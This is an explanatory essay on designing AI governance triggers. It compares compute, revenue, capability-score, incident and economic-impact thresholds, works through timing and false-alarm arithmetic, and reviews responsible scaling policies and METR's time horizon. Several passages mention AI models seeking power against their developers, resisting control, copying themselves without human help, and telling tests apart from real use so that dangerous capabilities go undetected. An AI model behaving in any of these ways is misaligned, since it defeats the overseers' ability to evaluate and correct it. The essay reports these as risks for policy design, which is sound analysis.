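# Observable Indicators or Aggregate Scores: Choosing What Triggers an AI Governance Rule

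## What a trigger is and what it can measure

In AI governance, a trigger is a rule that calls for a specified action when a measure crosses a set threshold. Because AI develops quickly, governments and AI companies write triggers to decide in advance how much is too much. How well a trigger works depends heavily on which measure they choose.

A rule can be triggered by a test score or by observed harm. For example, one rule might require a developer to hold back an AI model once it solves more than half the tasks on a test of hacking skill, while another might require a government to step in once AI-assisted attacks have shut three hospitals or a county has lost a thousand jobs to automation. The test-score rule can take effect before anyone is harmed, but only if the analysts who built the test are right that a high score means danger. The harm rule doesn't depend on that judgment, since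 anyone can see that a hospital has closed, but it takes effect only after the harm has occurred.

### The four parts

Every trigger needs a measure, a line, someone to do the measuring, and an action that follows. Here is an invented clause with a label on each part:

> If an accredited tester (who measures) finds that the share of tasks a model completes on a named hacking test (the measure) is above 50 percent (the line), the developer must delay the model's release by 90 days (what follows).

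Laws and company policies usually call the line a "threshold", and sometimes use that word for the whole rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds the value under more scrutiny. US banking law, for example, requires extra supervision for banks that hold $250 billion or more in assets. The definition doesn't specify who measures the quantity, although the report says that a poor choice of who measures could make a rule fail. Its example is an earlier AI policy in New York that let regulated firms decide whether it covered them, and there was widespread "null compliance".

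Most risks rise smoothly, so a drafter has to choose where to set the threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute, compares this to deciding how many hot days make a heatwave. Experts at a meeting the two organisations convened pointed out that any such threshold involves a value judgement about how safe is safe enough, and that a precise-looking probability can hide that judgement. Governments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit made an official set of thresholds a goal, but according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), nobody had published a single authoritative and generally accepted set by the start of 2026.

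A rule can also lack an action. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones, to estimate each year how many workers they displaced or hired because of AI. An earlier draft also taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. According to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), the sponsor dropped the tax because she had no clear answer about where the money would go. The bill that passed still specifies what to measure and who must measure it, but no number of lost jobs would trigger any action.

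### Five kinds of measure

The measures on offer fall into five kinds, which become available in roughly the order of a model's life.

The first kind of trigger measures resources. One such resource is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer has to budget for before training starts. Spending is another, and the revenue of the company doing the spending loosely fits here too. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), thresholds based on computing power, revenue and expenditure are the more common kind in regulation.

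Capability scores come from testing the finished model, or a late version of it. Similarly, laboratories test children's products against the US lead limit of 100 parts per million, without waiting for a child to fall ill.

A risk estimate combines what the model can do with who might misuse it and how well the safeguards hold, to give the likelihood and size of a harm. An industry comparison, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), rates risk estimates as the most directly linked to effects on society but the hardest to produce, since frontier AI has little accident history to draw on.

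After an AI system is released, reported incidents can trigger a rule, such as a breach, an injury or a fraud that somebody traces to the system. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that incident triggers work only if it is clear what counts as an incident, including patterns of small ones, and who holds which data at each stage.

Social and economic effects, such as layoffs or a change in the unemployment rate, tend to appear last. The number of people who use a model does not fit neatly with these effects, because it measures how many people a harm could reach, even if no one has been harmed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* still classifies it as a measure of impact, and the EU already gives online platforms extra duties at 45 million monthly users.

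Some companies use "outcome-based thresholds", which, despite the name, measure capability and risk rather than events that have already happened. As the Frontier Model Forum describes them, these thresholds start from a list of intolerable outcomes, and the company then assesses whether a model could uniquely enable someone to bring one about.

### Seen or inferred, one event or a total

People often frame the choice of measure as observable indicators against aggregate scores. That framing runs two questions together. One is whether the measure is something people see or something analysts infer. The other is whether it concerns one local event or adds many things up. Any combination of answers is possible:

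| | One event or one test | A total or combined number |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen** | A data theft at one hospital; layoffs at one employer | The unemployment rate; the number of incidents in a year |
| **Inferred** | One dangerous-capability test on one model | A capability index; an overall risk estimate |

The unemployment rate is highly aggregate, but it adds up real people out of work. A single dangerous-capability test aggregates only the answers to its own questions. The tester can see those answers but not a criminal succeeding with the model's help, which is what the rule is meant to prevent. Training compute doesn't fit the table well. Engineers can count it more exactly than economists can count the unemployed, but it is an input to a model, not an effect on anyone.

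So a person who says "use observable indicators, not aggregate scores" might be making either of two objections. One is to relying on expert inference, which rules out the hacking test but not the unemployment rate. The other is that totals hide local harm, since a national average can hold steady while one town's main employer closes. That objection rules out the unemployment rate but allows the hacking test. A drafter has to know which objection is meant before trying to address it.

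Observing an effect also doesn't establish its cause. A layoff is visible, but identifying AI's part in it usually takes some inference. Under the New York bill, employers would estimate how many jobs were lost "in whole or in part" to AI, which will take a good deal of judgement. The top row of the table therefore depends on analysts more than it appears to, though the disputes there are about what caused a harm, not whether it exists.

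### Proxies, early signs and errors

A proxy is a measure used in place of something we care about but can't easily measure. Capability scores are proxies for danger. Training compute is in turn a proxy for capability, because more compute has tended to produce more capable models.

What a test measures can be several steps removed from the risk itself. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Holden Karnofsky considered a model that could coach a novice in building a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal test would give novices the model and basic equipment, give a control group only the equipment, and see who succeeded. Nobody can run that test, because success means a real weapon. Researchers could substitute a pathogen that poses similar difficulties but doesn't spread among humans, which is safer but slow and expensive. Most evaluators therefore asked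 the model questions about biology and chemistry, or set it similarly simple tasks.

Those cheap tests are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them probably couldn't coach a terrorist, but one that does well might or might not be able to. A rule that fires on a good score will therefore produce some false alarms (firing when there is no danger) in exchange for fewer misses (not firing when there is). Other flaws in testing can cause either error. Clumsy prompting can fail to reveal an ability the model has, and a model that memorised the answers from the web can look more able than it is.

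*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that false alarms erode a rule's credibility and build pressure to relax it, while misses let harm accumulate undetected. How much damage a false alarm does depends heavily on the action it triggers. A drafter can tolerate many false alarms if they lead only to another round of tests, but a few may be enough to end the rule if they take a product off the market.

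Indicators differ in timing as well as accuracy. A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs, and a lagging indicator changes during or after it. Capability scores are generally leading indicators, and unemployment is a lagging one. To get even earlier warning, the evaluator Apollo Research has proposed looking for precursor capabilities, the component skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous. An incident can be both kinds of indicator, since a small breach comes too late for its own victims but may be an early sign of a larger one. Late measures also limit what a rule can require. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes that a regulator can hardly expect a developer to have followed special practices for its training data if the developer learns only after release that it has crossed the threshold.

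### Where the idea of agreeing triggers in advance came from

In AI, the idea took its present shape in September 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* under its earlier name, ARC Evals. METR asked each developer to state in advance which observed capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, what protections it relied on, how it would test for warning signs, what it would do if a model passed the limits (including pausing), and how outsiders could check that it kept these commitments. METR admitted that the science of testing was too new for it to promise early warnings without constant false alarms.

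In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, describes an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if they are not ready. In his worked example, the trigger is a model that gives a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Part of the appeal was political, because someone who expects such a model next year and someone who expects it never can make the same commitment. The sceptic expects to have to do little more than the testing.

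Anthropic adopted the first such policy that same September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by that December, nine of which set capability thresholds. Most of those thresholds are described in words rather than as scores. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, is met by a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. METR names xAI and Magic as exceptions that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

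According to the retrospective post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one hope behind the early policies was that lawmakers would treat voluntary practice as a minimum standard for regulation. Lawmakers did so to some extent, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that built on the company frameworks.

The promised action proved the weak part when, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if a model reached a set capability before the company could be certain of its safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old pledge as a "binary trigger" and reported an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic (2026) said the new version drew on more than two years' experience with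 the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Karnofsky himself argued for the change and now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The episode is evidence against binary promises that one company makes alone, but much weaker evidence against a trigger that binds every competitor.

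Nearly all of this work falls in the "inferred" row of the table. Mengesha criticizes company triggers for being internal and technical, and wants at least some of them to rest on external measures of AI's effects on society. Karnofsky had conceded part of this point in 2024, when he wrote that if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete catastrophes but fit poorly where harm builds up over many smaller incidents.

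### What experts want from a line

The best evidence on expert opinion comes from Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. In autumn 2024, they invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI advisers, to rate 98 statements about thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. An open consultation on the OECD's website, with six free-text questions, drew another 45 participants.

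Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (a mean of 1.56). They also wanted thresholds to be future-proof (1.47) and enforceable by governments (1.46). They gave much less support to the statement that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative (0.62), and about a third took no side on it.

Schuett and colleagues used "future-proof" to mean that someone updates the threshold often, not that it stays the same for years. Anthropic's policy does very well by that standard, since METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, five of them from February 2026 onwards. A drafter who wants a threshold to last will probably want some control over who may change it. The respondents seem to have shared this concern. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), rejected letting AI companies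 set them alone (−1.43), and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and affected people (1.08).

Respondents agreed less about what should follow. They wanted companies to examine any model that exceeds a risk threshold more closely before releasing it (1.49), but their average was exactly zero on whether to treat such a threshold as a strict rule for deployment. Private-sector respondents were also much less supportive than the rest of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33).

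None of this settles the choice between scores and observed effects, because the survey barely covered it. The survey defined thresholds on compute, capabilities and estimated risk, and "red lines" for capabilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. None of its statements were about counting incidents or lost jobs. In the consultation, people could suggest their own measures. Fourteen mentioned deployment context and the number of users, and five proposed a threshold for economic impact.

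## Working out how much warning the decision needs

Before choosing a measure, a drafter should write down the harm the rule should prevent, the action that would prevent it, and how long that action takes. An order to protect a model from thieves will not prevent a theft one month later if the protection takes six months to build.

Some of the most important protections take a long time to put in place. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists three that could need long preparation: security strong enough to stop outsiders stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), safeguards that users can't talk the model out of, and a plan for detecting or countering a model that seeks power against its developers' wishes. Karnofsky thinks quick, cheap protections don't need a trigger, because a developer can adopt them as soon as the risk seems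 even somewhat plausible.

### The timing condition

A trigger's lead time is the time between its firing and the harm. The trigger can work only if its lead time is longer than the total time needed to measure, decide and act.

Suppose the harm is the theft of a model that can run serious cyberattacks, and the action is to secure its weights. Testing takes one month, the decision two and the security work six, for a total of nine months. The model's ability is measured by the longest hacking job it can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it will grow by a factor of 2^2.25, or about 4.8, in nine months. The test may also understate the model's ability by a factor of two, so a model that scores 10 hours might manage 20. The trigger must therefore be set at the dangerous level divided by about 9.5 (2^2.25 × 2). If the danger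 starts at 95-hour jobs, the rule has to take effect at 10 hours.

In general:

> line = dangerous level ÷ (measurement error × 2^(response time ÷ doubling time))

The result depends heavily on both times. This table gives the number of times below the dangerous level at which the line must sit, with the same factor of two for measurement error:

| The measure doubles every | 3-month response | 9-month response | 3-year response |
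|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.6 | 4.4 | 45 |
| 4 months | 3.4 | 9.5 | 1,024 |
| 2 months | 5.7 | 45 | 524,288 |

The last column roughly describes a legislature that starts writing a law only once the line is crossed. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that Congress can take several years to act. With a four-month doubling time and a three-year response, Congress would have to start when models could do hacking jobs of about six minutes, which probably wouldn't alarm anyone. The practical answer is to pass the law first, with the trigger in it, so that only the testing, the decision and the protective work remain.

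A drafter should also allow for changes in the doubling time. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a threshold that had been safe would be much too high.

Infrequent testing also adds to the delay. If testers examine a model only every three months, it could cross the line the day after a test. The nine months would then become twelve, and the line would have to move from 9.5 times below the dangerous level to 16 times below it. More accurate tests can make this worse. Karnofsky's "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice, would leave much less room for error than a quiz, but they would be slow.

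None of this helps if the dangerous level itself is wrong, because that error moves the rule's threshold as far as an error in the test does. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recall that in the 1930s the findings of Kehoe, one leading authority on lead in the environment, came to determine the limit for safe exposure, and that limit was mistaken.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

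A line set well below the danger will fire for many models that turn out to be harmless. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C_false the cost of acting when there is no danger, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when there is. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

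> p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose that 2 percent of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 16 of the 114 flagged models are dangerous, so a flagged model has about a 14 percent chance of being dangerous.

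A test can be worth acting on even if its alarms are wrong six times out of seven. Each alarm then means a 14 percent chance of catastrophe. If a missed catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should delay whenever that chance is above 1 percent, so the alarm is more than enough. If a missed catastrophe is only four times as bad, the cut-off rises to 20 percent and the same alarm isn't enough.

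If missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the cut-off is 1 percent, and the original 2 percent is already above it before anyone runs the test. The test can still clear a model. Of the 886 models that it doesn't flag, only 4 are dangerous, or about 0.45 percent, which is low enough to go ahead. So where a miss would be very harmful, it makes sense for the rule to hold a model back by default and release it if the test doesn't flag it.

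The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes both designs. Some early warning systems call for protections when new evidence of risk appears, while others require developers to show evidence of safety before they release a model. Several companies came close to the second approach in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that these companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

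The costs are much harder to estimate than the arithmetic makes them look. By Karnofsky's standard, a protection should reduce expected damage by more than it costs, including the cost of delaying useful applications. Since that cost could be large, he looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. He accepts that judgements about likelihood and tolerance for risk will always play a large part.

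C_miss should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If the action comes in time to prevent only half the harm, the cut-off in the example rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. If it comes too late to prevent any, C_miss is zero, and no probability of danger is high enough to justify acting.

### Which harms can wait for observed effects

A trigger based on observed effects can't help the first victims, but it can still protect everyone after them if most of the harm is yet to come and the response is fast enough.

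Fraud is a good candidate for a rule that waits for real cases. Karnofsky suggests that if a model proved highly useful for fraud, early incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, before the losses grew too large. Frauds are frequent, victims usually notice them, and a bank can often repay the money, so waiting does relatively little harm. Regulators can also learn from the cases how the criminals work.

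*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a similar pattern with pollution. Millions of dirty cars reached the roads before anyone began to clean them up, but regulation eventually caught up. The article counts this as a success only if nature can absorb the damage without a sudden collapse or an irreversible change.

Rare, fast and irreversible harms may give too little warning. If a terrorist used a model's advice to start a pandemic, it might be too late to contain it by the time anyone observed the first effect. There would also be few small cases to learn from. The UCLA article finds the same difficulty with nuclear power, where most operators never experience a severe accident. It argues that the industry has nevertheless managed its risks well, because engineers built several layers of protection and a small number of competent organisations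 ran the plants and tracked minor failures. These precautions were in place before the accidents they guarded against.

The most dramatic harms are not reliably the largest, though. The UCLA article puts Chernobyl's eventual toll at about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, plus roughly 35 people who died soon after the accident. In 2010, coal-fired power was killing an estimated 13,200 people a year in the United States. A drafter who reserves early action for dramatic harms could neglect a larger one that occurs steadily.

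Some frequent harms are also hard to see. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had worked with AI for several months became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without it. Nobody would notice that loss while the clinicians were using AI. A regulator could wait for such an effect to appear only if somebody regularly tested the clinicians without AI.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

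In 1980, David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling), because businesses and habits have formed around the technology and people who profit from it resist change.

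Genus and Stirling argue that scholars who cite Collingridge's dilemma often neglect his remedies. He favoured decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to correct, and he wanted societies to keep several technical options open. He thought technologies were especially hard to correct if they had long lead times, were built in large units, and required heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. AI increasingly fits that description, since developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

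Bengio and colleagues call much the same problem in AI an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities advance quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They recommend neither course, but they give a reason to doubt that time alone will bring better evidence. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

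*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses history to argue against waiting. It points out that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, and protected those industries. Too high a standard of proof can also lead policymakers to neglect certain risks systematically. The paper concludes that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, by making the risks easier to identify and study. Such rules impose relatively little burden if the danger turns out to be imaginary, so a drafter can justify them even when the probability of harm is low.

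Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defends having waited. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 his company could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but nobody knew what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. Laws written then were likely to create pointless paperwork and miss the most important dangers, so Anthropic supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

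By 2026 Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough for binding rules. He now wants independent testers to examine models trained with more than a set amount of compute for four kinds of risk, and wants the government to be able to block a release. He also worries that policymakers' early actions are at least a year behind the technology. Waiting probably made it easier to say what a rule should test for, but it left less time to act. Amodei had an interest in the outcome, because early laws would have bound his own company, but the rules he now proposes would bind it too.

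A drafter gains more by waiting when the harm is unfamiliar. The UCLA article observes that a new technology can cause damage in well-understood ways. A new engine still emits known pollutants, and regulators can limit them without understanding the whole engine. Similarly, a drafter writing a rule against AI-assisted fraud can draw on long experience with fraud. Drafters have no such experience with a model that resists its developers' control, so an early rule against that is more likely to target the wrong thing. But this is also one of the harms for which waiting could be most dangerous.

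### Conditional pauses

One option is to agree now on a rule that restricts development only if a set condition is later met. A conditional pause is an if-then commitment of this kind, in which the developer stops development until it can show that the risk won't materialise. The condition might be that a model completes 80 percent of the steps needed to copy itself and keep running without human help, with 80 percent reliability. An immediate pause would instead stop all work on models above a certain size, whatever they could do.

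Supporters of the conditional version argue that it gives safety researchers time to study more powerful models, which are closer to the ones that might be dangerous. They also expect it to attract more support, since nobody has to give up anything they are already doing and most people can accept that a very dangerous system shouldn't be built. Evidence of danger should also strengthen the will to pause, so a pause that starts later might last longer.

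An immediate pause is easier to explain than a conditional one and gives developers fewer details to manipulate. It also avoids the worst failure of a conditional pause, in which the tests miss the danger and nobody stops. Supporters of a conditional pause reply that the threshold for pausing can be set low enough to make this very unlikely, which means accepting more false alarms. Either kind of pause could let less cautious rivals catch up, and progress might be unusually fast after it ended.

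The conditional version is stronger for most purposes, but it still has to meet the timing condition. International agreements on climate and nuclear arms took years to negotiate, so governments that want a conditional pause across borders would have to start talks long before any model approached the threshold that triggers it.

### Whether a score can work as a fire alarm

Even a trigger that fires in time can fail if people don't react. Yudkowsky (2017) makes the best-known argument on this point in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which concerns AI that matches human thinking in all areas. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who pretended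 not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so each stays calm while checking whether the others are worried. A fire alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there is an alarm and knows that everyone else knows, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. He considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false, yet people act more readily on the alarm.

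He expects no such moment for advanced AI, because people can always argue about what a technical advance means. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many concluded that chess was easier than they had thought. Experts close to a breakthrough can also misjudge how far away it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

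A capability score has the same weakness when used as a trigger. Few people follow it, and those who dislike the result can dispute the test. A hospital closure is much harder to dispute, and everyone in town knows that their neighbours have heard about it.

Grace (2021) replies that real fire alarms don't work this way. In a rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks concern about a danger usually grows as evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking early. On that view, society can respond to AI without a single decisive event, though perhaps more slowly than it should.

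Grace does see one way alarms may help. An alarm provides evidence that doesn't depend on one person's judgement, so someone who wants to leave can defend the decision. A score can do the same if people agree on the test and the threshold before they know the result. An official who delays a model can then point to the rule instead of defending a hunch.

Events since then suggest that a model's capabilities can alarm policymakers before a disaster happens. Amodei credits Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with making the risks to cybersecurity undeniable, and he reports that many policymakers have become more open to acting. By his account, they changed their minds because of the discovery of what a model could do to real security, which is easier to grasp than a rise in an index.

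A reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood. Regulators and developers could likewise rehearse their response to a mock test result, including the decision and the protective work. A rehearsal would also show how long each step takes, which the drafter needs to know to set the threshold.

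## Setting a line on computing power and capability scores

A drafter has to say which developers a law covers before anyone can test their models, so most laws on frontier AI start with training compute. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, and outsiders can check the figure. Capability scores come later and cost more to produce, but they measure something closer to what the rule is meant to control.

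### Counting the computation

For the kind of model behind today's chatbots, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

> C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should count only the parameters used for each token.

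Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) FLOP, or 3.6 × 10^25. That is over the EU AI Act's line of 10^25 and under California's line of 10^26. The developer would have crossed the EU line after about 4.2 trillion tokens and would need about 42 trillion to cross California's.

A regulator can check the answer by counting chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, training the example model would take 10,000 chips about 19 weeks. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely reach their rated speed. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud provider can confirm the total without learning how the model works.

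There is no agreed standard for counting training compute. Heim and Koessler aren't very worried by this, because compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a twofold counting error equals about six months of growth. They would count only the main training run, since later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent and at most about 14 percent. An introductory clause of the EU Act suggests counting all compute used to improve the model before release, including compute used to generate synthetic training data. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning after the main run, so whether a model exceeds the threshold can now depend on which of these methods is used. A drafter should therefore specify in the rule which compute counts.

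### Who the laws cover

The EU AI Act's compute threshold applies to companies of any size. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

California's SB 53 sets its compute line ten times higher, at 10^26, and adds a revenue line. Any developer over the compute line has some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest ones, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two lines, and Illinois's SB 315 follows the same design.

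In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a different combination for US federal law. A developer would be covered if it trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Three invented developers show how much these choices matter:

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
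|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP; earns $2 billion from AI and spends $3 billion on research | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP; earns $100 million and spends $300 million on research | Covered | Lighter duties only | Not covered |
| Trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP; earns nothing and spends $2 billion on research | Covered | Lighter duties only | Covered |

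The reason to have a line on spending is to cover developers like the last one. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train the most capable model in the world and still avoid California's heaviest duties. Exempting smaller companies carries a risk, since the middle developer's model is as large as the last developer's and could be just as dangerous.

Revenue and spending show who can afford to comply but indicate very little about danger, so they work best as an exemption for small developers, on top of some other measure. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would go further and apply its full licensing scheme only above very large revenue and AI-spending thresholds, according to Mowshowitz's first look at the bill in *AI #179 Part 2*. One early objection he describes is that the regulator could later move those thresholds.

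### Why compute drifts away from capability

At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs take about 20 months to go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so a fixed line covers more developers over time. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute, so dangerous models can start to appear below the line. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, a developer could match today's 10^26 model two years from now with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would have no obligations under SB 53 for that model, even though it would be as capable as the models the law was written to cover.

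Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer by a company that develops models itself, describes several ways this happens. It draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab. Developers can remove duplicates and poor material from the training data, or use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. They can also give a finished model tools or let it reason at length before it answers, which moves computing from training to run time, where a line on training compute doesn't count it.

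Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By those estimates, the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 to 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP, well above California's line.

Cohere's most striking evidence is that small models now beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But this comparison exaggerates the problem, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so they used roughly 3.8 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP respectively. Llama had 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute. Even so, compute failed as a proxy for capability in this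 case, less than a year after Falcon's release.

Hooker concludes that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Cohere adds that risk also depends on the training data, the safety work and how people use a model, none of which compute measures. It worries that developers will focus on staying under the threshold instead of addressing the risks.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They argue that critics mistake its purpose, which is to serve as the first of two filters and pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests would be a better guide to danger, but nobody can run them before the model exists. A developer that uses less compute to avoid the line also generally gets a weaker model, if its method stays the same.

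That defence is convincing for a duty to notify a regulator or run some tests, where a false alarm does little harm. It would not justify banning a model because of its compute alone, and Heim and Koessler don't claim that it would. The defence also depends on someone keeping the line up to date, and it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Regulators have reason to lower it as training methods improve, but also to raise it if cheaper chips bring smaller developers under the rule or if there is evidence that models of a given size are harmless.

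Anthropic's proposal would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and it suggests that a capability threshold may be needed as training gets cheaper. A drafter can also set separate lines for different fields. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a general line of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data, since these models can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

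### Scoring one dangerous ability

The simplest capability score measures one ability that could cause serious harm. To test how well a model can break into computer networks, for example, a tester might give it 50 hacking tasks and the tools a real attacker would have, then report the share of tasks it completes.

If the model completes 25 of the 50, its score is 50 percent, but chance alone gives that score a 95 percent margin of error of about 14 points either way. A rule with a line at 50 percent could easily misclassify a model whose true rate was 45 or 55 percent. With 200 tasks, the margin shrinks to about 7 points. The clause should specify whether the line applies to the score itself or to the top of its margin. Using the top would catch more dangerous models but also cause more false alarms.

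The number of attempts can matter even more. A model that completes a task 20 percent of the time has about an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The higher figure is what matters to an attacker who can retry without being caught, but a tester who allows one attempt will report 20 percent. Results can also depend heavily on the tools and computing power the model gets at run time. A clause worded only as "completes more than half the tasks" lets whoever runs the test choose all of these conditions.

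Even a very precise score doesn't determine where the line belongs. Setting the line requires connecting the tested tasks to harm, for example by finding out whether models that pass them can also break into real hospitals' networks.

### METR's time horizon

A percentage on a fixed set of tasks stops being informative once models complete nearly all of them. METR's time horizon avoids this for longer by measuring how long a task can get before the model starts to fail. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

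> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success.

A 50 percent success rate is a low standard for many purposes. If β is 0.6 and the time horizon at that rate is 10 hours, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 2 hours. A clause that specifies "a time horizon of 10 hours" without a success rate could therefore be off by a factor of five. The hours also measure how long the tasks take people. The model may finish much sooner, or run for longer at little cost.

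Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 14.5 hours in February 2026, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #157*. METR's 95 percent confidence interval was wide, roughly 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks and few of the remaining ones were long enough to test its limit. Developers have released considerably stronger models since then.

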